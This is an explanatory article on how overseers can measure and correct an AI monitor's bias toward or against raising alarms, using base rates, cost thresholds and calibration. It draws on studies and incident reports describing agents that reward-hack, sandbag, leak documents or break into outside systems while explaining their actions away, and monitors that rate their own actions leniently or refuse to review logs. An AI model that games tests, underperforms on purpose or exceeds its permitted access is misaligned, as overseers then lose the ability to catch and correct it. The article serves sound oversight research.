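# Can overseers correct for an AI monitor's known bias toward or against raising alarms?

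## What is an AI monitor, and what does it mean for one to be biased?

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines the actions, outputs or records of other AI systems and reports on them. Companies use monitors because AI systems produce far more work than people can read. The overseer is the person or organisation that receives the reports, decides what to do about them, and bears the consequences when the decision is wrong.

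A typical monitor reads the logs of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software largely unattended, and passes some sessions to a person. OpenAI runs such a monitor on its own internal agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, the system covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff had provoked the agents as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor also caught every incident that employees reported separately, but this comparison can't reveal incidents that both the employees and the monitor missed.

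Monitors report in two forms. A *flag* is a yes-or-no report that a case needs attention, and the absence of a flag is *silence*. A *score* is a graded report, such as a probability from 0 to 1 that something is wrong. A threshold turns a score into a flag. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple design in which the alarm goes off at the first step where a safety score drops below a set level.

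A *false alarm* is a flag on a harmless case, and a *miss* is a harmful case that the monitor does not flag. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, so the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose that coding agents run 100,000 sessions and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1 per cent. The monitor flags 95 per cent of harmful sessions (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 95 harmful sessions and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 54 of its 5,090 flags is correct. A session without a flag is very unlikely to be harmful, since only 5 of the 94,910 such sessions are, or about 1 in 19,000.

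Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. With base rate π, sensitivity H and false-alarm rate F:

share of flags that are real = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

The share of a monitor's alarms that are false depends heavily on how common attacks are, and published tests tend to hide this effect. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read an agent's record of tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken it over. One detector ranked a random attacked session above a random normal one 88 per cent of the time. With attacks at 2 per cent of sessions, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At the same error rates, about four in five flags would have been real if half of the sessions had been attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between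 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps, but a monitor that checks many actions will still raise many false alarms. At a rate of 1 per cent, a million harmless actions produce 10,000 of them (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). The rate also depends on what counts as one case. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a 5 per cent rate per step becomes a 40 per cent rate per task if a harmless task offers ten independent chances for an alarm. The overseer's review workload depends on the rate per task, whatever unit the developer used for testing.

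### The cost threshold

Whether one real case in 54 is a good return depends on what the two kinds of error cost. The rule that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful. Investigating it wastes the cost of a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and ignoring it incurs the cost of a miss with probability p. If correct decisions count as free, investigation is the cheaper option when

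p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

which rearranges to p > t, where

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This t is the *cost threshold*. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the matching theorem for scores. If a score is calibrated, meaning that cases scored 0.3 turn out harmful 30 per cent of the time, the threshold that minimises expected cost is exactly t. The formula can also be used to infer a person's view of the costs from their threshold. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20 per cent, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy.

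In the coding example, a flag has on average about a 1.9 per cent chance of being correct. Following it up is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm.

Evidence determines the probability of harm, p, but not the threshold for raising an alarm, t, which depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For example, an overseer who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 1 per cent. A monitor whose training heavily punished needless alarms might behave as if the ratio were 19, which gives it a threshold of 5 per cent. It would not flag a session with a 3 per cent chance of harm, though she would want to see it. Another monitor might behave as if the ratio were 999, which gives it a threshold of 0.1 per cent. It would flag a session with a 0.5 per cent chance of harm, which she would rather skip. The monitors and the overseer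 assign the same probabilities and differ only in their thresholds. Relative to this overseer, the first monitor is *reticent* and the second is *alarm-prone*, but either label could change for an overseer who weighs the two errors differently.

### Accuracy and bias

A monitor can therefore disappoint in two quite different ways. It may be poor at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, or it may tell them apart well and draw the line in the wrong place. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study observers of any kind, gives each of these its own number. It pictures the evidence as two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless and one for harmful cases, and a line above which the observer raises an alarm. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, where z converts a rate into a distance on the bell curve:

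d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′, measures accuracy as the distance between the two curves. (The theory calls it "sensitivity", a term also used for the hit rate.) The second, c, is the criterion, the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the observer is biased against raising alarms.

The monitor with 95 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms has a d′ of 3.29 and a c of exactly 0. In the table, that accuracy and the 100,000 sessions stay fixed, and only the line for raising a flag moves. The last column shows the total loss, measured in false alarms, for the overseer with the 99-to-1 weighting if she investigated every flag.

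| Threshold behind the flags | Criterion c | Harmful sessions caught, of 100 | False alarms | Flags that are real | Cost to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (alarm-prone) | 0 | 95 | 4,995 | 1 in 54 | 5,490 |
| 1% (the overseer's own) | 0.70 | 83 | about 940 | 1 in 12 | about 2,660 |
| 5% (reticent) | 1.20 | 67 | about 220 | 1 in 4 | about 3,480 |

A monitor with a criterion of 0 flags far too readily for this overseer, even though 0 sounds neutral. The flagged cases in the first row have an average probability of 1.9 per cent, which is above her threshold of 1 per cent. But the weakest of them have a probability of only 0.1 per cent, and she would be better off if the monitor didn't flag those. The reticent monitor also leaves her worse off than she needs to be, though its flags look more trustworthy than those of the other two monitors.

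The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. All three rows of the table lie on one such curve. Changing the monitor's bias moves it along its curve, while improving its accuracy moves the whole curve closer to the corner where it catches every harmful case and raises no false alarms. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold and equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one.

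Two language models can be about equally accurate and have opposite biases. Dong and colleagues compared two models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

A monitor's criterion can also shift without any loss in its ability to tell sound work from flawed work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's stated requirements. The models could always see the evidence of any error, and only the account of "verification steps" attached to each recommendation varied. False alarms rose from 39 per cent with no account to 60 per cent with the most elaborate one, and overall accuracy fell from 80 to 70 per cent. The models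 caught nearly every planted error throughout, and d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. With so few misses the estimate of d′ is imprecise, but nothing suggests a loss of ability. The detailed accounts removed the few remaining misses, but Chen and colleagues calculated that, for an even mix of sound and flawed work, this would justify the extra false alarms only if a miss were about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

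A shift toward raising fewer alarms is easy to mistake for better judgement. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked models to check mathematical solutions after a finished episode of checking and repairing a different solution. False alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. Because this drop could reflect either better judgement or more reluctance to flag, they also ran the same conditions on flawed solutions. They found that the criterion had shifted toward leniency, with no reliable change in discrimination (d′), although their test for d′ was only half as sensitive as their test for the criterion.

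The separation is approximate in practice. When *Represented but misread* (2026) told models that either 20 or 80 per cent of a set of texts came from an AI, the models' criterion for answering "AI" moved by 1.19 on average and their d′ by 0.14. Because a sentence in the prompt caused these changes, a measured bias applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, and an overseer who rewrites the instructions has to measure the bias again.

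### Evaluating the threshold

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks cases, but not which cases will reach the overseer. Simple accuracy is little better, because it treats false alarms and missed problems as equally serious, which corresponds to a decision threshold of one half. Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three 2024 machine-learning conferences they surveyed.

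Some recent work tests the alarm rule itself. Gao examined monitors that read a language model's internal activity and predict whether an agent will carry out an attacker's instructions. One had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold fixed in advance for a false-alarm budget of 5 per cent, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The sample was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had fixed beforehand, but it is hard to attribute that result to sample size. Two other monitors, set for a budget of 10 per cent, raised false alarms on 19 and 20 per cent of cases in the test. Gao also shows that it takes at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate stays within 5 per cent, and those cases can't be used to estimate how often a monitor misses unsafe attempts.

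Schirmer and colleagues also start with an error limit, choosing the threshold on labelled examples so that false alarms stay within it. This simple rule performed about as well as more elaborate statistical methods. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones, and Gao's monitors failed when they did not. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead starts from how much harm each kind of error does. It tests a range of thresholds for a guard for coding agents on 125 hand-labelled actions. It reports both the threshold whose errors do the least total harm and the one with the fewest false alarms among those that miss no dangerous actions. Choosing between the two requires judging how bad each kind of error is, which a measure of how well the guard ranks actions does not capture.

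### Fixed and strategic bias

Knowing a monitor's threshold for raising alarms helps an overseer only if the threshold doesn't change when she acts on that knowledge. A *fixed bias* is a tendency to over-report or under-report that does not change with how she uses the reports. The alarm-prone monitor in the table, for example, may have a low threshold built in. If the overseer can see calibrated scores, she can investigate only those above 1 per cent, which moves her from the first row to the second. If she sees only flags, she still knows that each one means a probability of 1.9 per cent.

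A *strategic bias* comes from the monitor's own aims and adapts to how the overseer responds. A monitor can have aims in this sense without having an inner life, as long as training rewarded it for what happens after a report, such as whether someone investigates, and not only for the report being correct. Suppose such a monitor favours investigating everything above 0.1 per cent, while the overseer acts only on scores above 1 per cent. The overseer will ignore a session with a true probability of 0.5 per cent if the monitor scores it truthfully, but will investigate if the monitor gives it 2 per cent. Once she notices the inflation and raises her bar to compensate, an even higher score serves the monitor's aim better. Even if she knows the monitor's threshold exactly, she may be unable to work back from the score to the probability. When reports are *cheap talk*, meaning that they are free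 to send, cannot be checked and bind nobody, theory predicts at best *partial pooling*, in which different cases get the same report and the overseer learns only which group a case belongs to.

An overseer's prospects of correcting a monitor's bias therefore depend heavily on whether the bias is fixed or strategic. Past records may not show which it is, since both kinds of monitor can have identical rates of hits and false alarms. She can learn more by changing what follows from the reports and seeing whether the reports change too. *Context Over Content* (2026) did something close to this by telling three AI judges of harmful content that their verdicts would lead to retraining, decommissioning or deployment. The share of "unsafe" verdicts fell or stayed level in 58 of 72 comparisons, so the bias was not wholly fixed. It is less clear whether it was strategic. The researchers had expected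 the prospect of deployment to make the judges stricter, but it made them more lenient, as did the prospects of retraining and decommissioning. That looks more like a general reaction to high stakes than an attempt to bring about a particular outcome.

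## How biased are current AI monitors, and in which direction?

Researchers need cases whose true status is already known to measure a monitor's bias. Such cases were scarce for AI agents until October 2025, when METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). MALT contains 10,919 transcripts, each a full log of an agent's attempt at a task. They cover 21 models and 403 tasks, mostly in software and research.

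METR focused on two kinds of misbehaviour. *Reward hacking* is getting a good score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. *Sandbagging* is deliberately performing worse than one could.

### How METR labelled its cases

METR searched its existing runs for odd scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from automated classification, and then reviewed each case by hand. It found 103 runs in which a model had hacked its reward without being prompted to.

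METR found no natural sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to sabotage tasks, give up early or refuse on a pretext. The model often mentioned these instructions in its written reasoning, which would have made the sandbagging trivial to detect, so METR had a second model edit the mentions out. The MALT dataset includes 1,505 of these prompted runs.

For comparison, reviewers confirmed that 1,014 other runs were harmless. METR labels a further 8,229 unreviewed runs as presumed harmless, but estimates that about 6 per cent of those labels are wrong. If METR tested its monitors on these runs, it would count some correct flags as false alarms, so it tested them only on the reviewed runs.

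The monitors were ordinary language models prompted to classify each run. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 per cent of the misbehaviour. Access to the agent's written reasoning made a large difference for sandbagging but little for reward hacking. METR suspects this is because a hack has to appear in the agent's code, while a deliberate mistake can look accidental.

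These results probably overstate how well the monitors perform. METR warns that the prompted cases are often obvious and that real agents might be subtler. The natural cases have a similar problem, since searching for odd scores and telltale words finds the hacks that are easiest to spot. METR also cautions that the frequency of misbehaviour in MALT is not useful for estimating how common it is elsewhere.

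### Monitors that flag too much

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests a year later. They used two of the original monitors, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they stayed close to METR's wording to keep the results comparable.

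At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80 per cent of sandbagging. Every model flagged a run in which OpenAI's o3, asked to build a system for solving programming problems, had rewritten the scoring function to always report success. The sandbagging figure is at the lower end of the range METR reported in 2025, so a year of progress in the underlying models had not obviously made sandbagging easier to catch.

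Because Hall and Thompson fixed the false-alarm rate, these figures measure how well the models separate good runs from bad ones, not whether each model is biased toward or against raising alarms. At a rate of 5 per cent, the auditors would raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, according to OpenTools' news summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*.

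Whether that is too many depends on the overseer. Two in five of those flags are real, so following them up is worthwhile for anyone who considers a miss more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Many overseers would gladly accept that if they had the staff. But that ratio is possible only if misbehaviour is fairly common. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, between 3 and 5 per cent of runs must contain misbehaviour. In the earlier coding example, only 0.1 per cent of sessions were harmful, so the same false-alarm rate meant more than 50 false alarms for each real catch.

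Hall and Thompson found that trying to catch more of the real problems meant sifting through more false alarms. They conclude that it isn't feasible to catch nearly every case with the models they tested, but that the models are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The two uses differ because an overseer who knows a model's error rates can correct the overall estimate for them, but still can't tell which flags are false.

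Researchers can see a model's own bias toward or against flagging when they ask it for a probability and apply the same cut-off to every model. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined data on reward hacking from eleven public datasets, including MALT, and tested six off-the-shelf models on 5,021 transcripts from six of those datasets. Each model received the same prompt and estimated the probability that a transcript showed reward hacking. In the table, any estimate of at least one half counts as a flag.

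| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 93.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 86.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 89.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 9.4% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 75.3% |

The highest false-alarm rate is 16 times the lowest. GPT-5 Nano gave many harmless transcripts middling or high scores, so a cut-off of one half turned more than a third of them into flags. A higher cut-off would reduce those false alarms, but the low AUROC means that GPT-5 Nano would still be a worse detector than the others. Grok 4.1 Fast is a purer case of a different threshold. It ranked transcripts as well as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did, yet raised about four times as many false alarms. (The comparison is rough, because Grok's provider withdrew the model before Quan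 and colleagues could test it on MALT.)

The wording of a prompt can also make a monitor flag too much. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses, with one harmful and one harmless response to the same request in each pair. One prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, while the other also required the monitor to quote evidence whenever it reported misbehaviour. For plain safety violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request, requiring evidence reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. Yang and colleagues think this requirement encourages models to read too much into easily quoted passages.

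### Monitors that flag too little

The detectors in RH-Detect with low false-alarm rates did much worse on transcripts that resemble real agent work. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, consist of long sessions in which an agent uses tools. For the four strongest models that Quan and colleagues could test on every source, sensitivity was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on these two datasets than on the rest. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell by only 11 to 16 points, so specificity changed by at most about eight points and the additional errors were mostly misses. AUROC also fell, which means the models were worse at telling the cases apart, not just less likely to flag a transcript. The datasets also differ in length, subject and labelling, any of which could have contributed.

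A monitor may also be lenient because of where an action appears in its conversation, which alternates between the user's turns and the model's own. Developers often have an agent check its own work by asking it a follow-up question. This is simple to build and saves computation because the model has already processed the session. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of self-check with a fresh conversation in which the user presents the action for review.

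They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in four main settings:

- The models repaired real software and rated whether their repairs were correct, with the software's own tests supplying the answer.
- They repaired code in which Khullar and colleagues had planted comments that encouraged insecure solutions. The experiment kept only the repairs that followed those comments.
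- They rated the risk of actions in 200 prepared computer-use situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
- They acted as an assistant with access to a company's email and could leak confidential documents while under threat of replacement.

Across these settings, models rated actions as safer or more correct when the actions appeared as their own. Every model showed this effect, though not always in every setting. In one setting, a monitor became five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted comment. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving models more room to reason before answering did not consistently help.

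The bias also made the monitors less accurate. In the test on software repairs, the AUROC was 0.99 for reviews in a fresh conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated its repair in a later turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in a single response. Ratings rose more for faulty repairs than for sound ones, which brought the two groups closer together. An overseer could not recover the lost accuracy by subtracting the average inflation from every score.

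Telling a model that it wrote the code does not alone trigger the bias. Average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias was also weak or absent in most settings when the model had not produced the action, even if Khullar and colleagues placed it in the model's own turn. In the test on software repairs, the AUROC for another model's work stayed at 0.99. In the prepared computer-use situations, however, some ratings shifted even though the model had not produced the action.

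A developer who tests a self-monitor on a stored set of other models' work could therefore miss the problem and choose the wrong threshold. Copying the transcript into a new conversation before asking for a verdict easily fixes this. Khullar and colleagues think it very unlikely that these models were scheming to protect themselves, and the experiments give no evidence that the ratings depended on what an overseer would do with them. The bias looks fixed, in the sense introduced earlier, but only for a given prompt format.

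A monitor can still be lenient in a fresh conversation, because the transcript it reads usually includes the agent's explanation of what it was doing. METR used AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading.

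Anthropic described a similar failure in September 2026, in its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the event caught all but the most worrying one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors concluded the same. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

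This complicates METR's finding that written reasoning helps monitors detect sandbagging. In MALT, the reasoning often amounted to a confession because METR had told the model to sabotage its work, whereas Mythos 5's reasoning was a justification. A monitor that can read an agent's reasoning may therefore catch more of the misbehaviour that the agent admits to but less of what it explains away.

### When the monitor notices but no alarm goes off

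The software around a monitor can also cause an overseer to receive too few alarms. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A built-in AI judge graded the agent's conversations, and a separate automatic check, the gate, decided whether each one counted as a failure. Zhang and colleagues compared the outcome with an exhaustive human review of the same conversations.

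In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the system had caught two. With so few problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 6 to 55 per cent. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, and the gate had flagged none. Pooling the recurring problems from several batches gives a catch rate of about 18 per cent, the "one in five" of the title. All of these results come from one product, and the batches counted different things, so the exact figure matters less than the consistently low estimates.

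The judge was not especially reluctant to report problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations (57 per cent). Of these notes, 114 concerned the contents of the customer's cart or whether the customer had confirmed the order. But the judge could score only how well the agent understood the customer's intention, matched the brand's voice and personalised the service, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The gate did not use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules, and it passed all 220.

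The judge also had blind spots. It was better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than faults that require comparing several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered. Still, an overseer who saw only the gate's output would have concluded that the judge was too reluctant to raise alarms, and might have told it to be stricter. That would not have changed the output, because the judge's notes could not affect it. The overseer also could not have estimated the true defect rate from the flags, since no statistical correction can recover it from a count that is always zero.

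### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for its incidents shows how much material a monitor may have to cover. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts from security exercises in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and in July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August, while assembling files for an independent investigation by METR, and found the fourth incident among them.

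It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first scan narrowed the material that Claude had to read, and did not judge harm. A web address in a log is not evidence of wrongdoing, so the 9.2 million transcripts were not alarms, and comparing them with the four incidents does not give a false-alarm rate. The scan could have missed incidents, because Claude never saw the transcripts that were filtered out. Finding the four incidents again is only a modest test of the search, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

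False alarms become a problem at the second stage. The tests by METR and by Hall and Thompson used a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. At that rate, Claude would have wrongly flagged about 460,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts. A search on this scale needs a much lower rate, or further rounds of automated review before people see the results.

### Is one direction typical?

AI monitors do not typically lean in one direction. The 22 models that Yang and colleagues tested had miss rates from below 10 per cent to about 70 per cent, and their false-alarm rates varied about as widely. Two Llama 3.1 models often flagged harmless responses, while GPT-oss-120b and Grok 4 Fast rarely did. Models with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54), as one would expect if they differ partly in their threshold for raising an alarm. The correlation is only moderate because they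 also differ in ability, and many were worse than some other model on both measures. Open-source models missed more misbehaviour than proprietary ones.

The same monitor can be biased in different directions for different kinds of misbehaviour. In the same benchmark, monitors missed many cases of sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a suggested wrong answer, and raised few false alarms about it. They missed plain safety violations less often and, with the prompt that demanded evidence, raised many more false alarms about them than about sycophancy. Bias also varies within a model family. Grok 4 Fast was among the least alarm-prone models in Yang and colleagues' tests, whereas Grok 4.1 Fast had the second-highest false-alarm rate in RH-Detect.

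Training can bias the same model strongly in either direction. Yang and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on different kinds of misbehaviour. The original model missed 59 per cent of insecure code. The copy trained on insecure code missed none, with a false-alarm rate of only 3 per cent in that category, but it missed 86 per cent of the cases in which a model had gamed a coding task. The copy trained on sycophantic answers missed few cases of almost any kind of misbehaviour, but it flagged between 64 and 93 per cent of harmless responses. In other experiments, auditors have learned to manufacture alarming findings.

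Some narrower patterns look more dependable. Models reviewing their own work in the same conversation lean against raising alarms, and the detectors in RH-Detect missed more in long agent sessions than in short exchanges. But an overseer still has to measure her own monitor's bias, because she can't infer its size from a published benchmark. She has to test the model and prompt she uses on the kind of transcript she monitors, and count the reports that reach her after any software in between has filtered them.

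## If the bias is fixed, can the overseer undo it?

If the overseer has measured her monitor's bias and knows it will stay the same however she uses the reports, she can undo all of it when the monitor gives her suitable scores. She can undo much less when it gives her only flags. If she gets only a count of flags, she can correct the total but learns nothing about individual cases.

### Scores

A monitor might exaggerate by multiplying the odds of harm by ten, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A session with a 1 per cent chance of harm has odds of 1 to 99, which the monitor raises to 10 to 99, a score of 9.2 per cent. A session with a 0.1 per cent chance of harm gets a score of almost exactly 1 per cent. An overseer whose threshold for investigating is 1 per cent, and who takes these scores at face value, will investigate everything above about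 0.1 per cent. In the earlier example of 100,000 coding sessions, she would bear the alarm-prone monitor's losses, equivalent to 5,490 false alarms, instead of the roughly 2,660 she would bear at her own threshold.

If the overseer knows about the factor of ten, she can divide it out, or leave the scores alone and investigate only sessions that score above 9.2 per cent. Either way, she investigates the same sessions she would have chosen with an unbiased monitor. The same holds for any known distortion that is strictly increasing, meaning that it always gives a likelier case a higher score. If the monitor reports s = g(p), each score comes from only one probability, which the overseer can recover as p = g⁻¹(s).

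In practice she has to estimate the curve g from cases whose outcome she knows. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into observed frequencies. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) applied it to scores for how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. The scores were too low, partly because training had given correct answers less weight. Rescaling cut the average gap between score and observed frequency from 0.22 to 0.006. It did not change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stayed the same. Before rescaling, the scores did no better on a standard measure of probability forecasts than giving every answer the same probability. Afterwards they did better than every other method in the comparison, although rescaling had added no information about which answers were more likely to be correct.

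The overseer cannot invert the curve where it is flat, because sessions with different risks get the same score. Suppose a monitor gives its top score of 100 to 400 sessions, of which 40 have a 90 per cent chance of being harmful and 360 have a 1 per cent chance. About 40 of the 400 will turn out to be harmful, so the best the overseer can do is read a score of 100 as 10 per cent. This corrected score is perfectly calibrated, but it does not separate the two groups. If her threshold for investigating is 5 per cent, she investigates all 400, including 360 that she would rather have skipped. If it is 20 per cent, she investigates none and misses all 40 or so harmful sessions, about 36 of which she would have caught with undistorted scores.

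Language models bunch their scores in this way. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six models rated their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4 per cent of the items, and GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, though the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) also found that scores ranked cases well but took few distinct values, across 25 pairings of models and datasets. In one pairing, there were only two places to set a threshold, so an overseer with a fixed number of reviewers might have to choose between sending them far too few cases and far too many.

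For this reason, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats bunching as a failure of validity, not calibration. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against basing fine-grained decisions on scores that cluster near the top. It also warns that the tone of a prompt can raise a model's stated confidence without making it more informative. Most of this work concerns models' confidence in their own answers, and a monitor's harm scores may bunch elsewhere, perhaps near zero. An overseer can find out where they bunch by counting how often each score occurs, before labelling any cases.

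If the scores bunch together, the overseer has to get finer-grained scores from the monitor. In the granularity study, combining a monitor's answers to several sub-questions or prompts produced more distinct score levels in 22 of the 25 pairings, but it did not improve the ranking.

### Flags

A flag is the extreme case of bunching, with only two possible reports. Bayes' theorem, in the form given earlier, tells the overseer how likely a flagged case is to be harmful. The matching formula for silence is

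share of silent cases that are harmful = π(1 − H) / (π(1 − H) + (1 − π)(1 − F))

where π is again the base rate, H the sensitivity and F the false-alarm rate.

These formulas can lead an overseer to trust one monitor's flags much more than another's. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI tools that look for fabricated citations in scientific papers. If about 2 per cent of citations are fabricated, roughly 16 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags are correct, compared with 10 to 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 and 4 per cent for GPT-5.1.

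But she can only reinterpret the flags as a group. In the coding example, the alarm-prone monitor's flags have an average probability of harm of 1.9 per cent, which is above her threshold of 1 per cent, so she should follow up all of them, as she would have without knowing about the bias. About 33 of the nearly 100,000 sessions that the reticent monitor doesn't flag are harmful, a rate of 0.03 per cent, so she should not follow those up. Knowing the exact bias doesn't change what she does in either case, and she still bears the full extra losses it causes.

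Knowing the bias helps more when it leads the overseer to ignore the monitor. Suppose she considers a miss only 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives her a threshold of 5 per cent. Following up the alarm-prone monitor's flags would be as bad as 5,090 false alarms, while ignoring them would be as bad as 1,900, so she is right to ignore them. If the same monitor had flagged cases at her threshold, though, the total harm would have equalled only about 850 false alarms. Using Bayes' theorem, she avoids the worst effects of the bias, but she gets no benefit from the monitor's skill at telling cases apart.

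### Totals

An overseer may also want to know what share of all sessions is harmful, and whether it is rising. The share that the monitor flags is a bad estimate of this, as Rogan and Gladen showed for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The correction that bears their names takes two lines of algebra. Let q be the share of all cases that the monitor flags. It flags harmful cases at the rate H and harmless ones at the rate F, so

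q = πH + (1 − π)F = F + π(H − F)

and therefore

π = (q − F) / (H − F)

The numerator subtracts the flags that the monitor would raise if nothing were harmful. Dividing by the denominator corrects for the harmful cases the monitor misses. Most papers write the denominator as sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J.

Suppose the monitor's sensitivity and specificity are both 95 per cent and it flags 6 per cent of sessions. The true rate of harmful sessions is then (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 1.1 per cent. Of 100,000 sessions, about 1,110 are harmful. The monitor flags about 1,055 of these and misses about 55. The overseer now knows that about 4,940 of her 6,000 flags are false, but she doesn't know which ones, so each flag still has an 18 per cent chance of being real.

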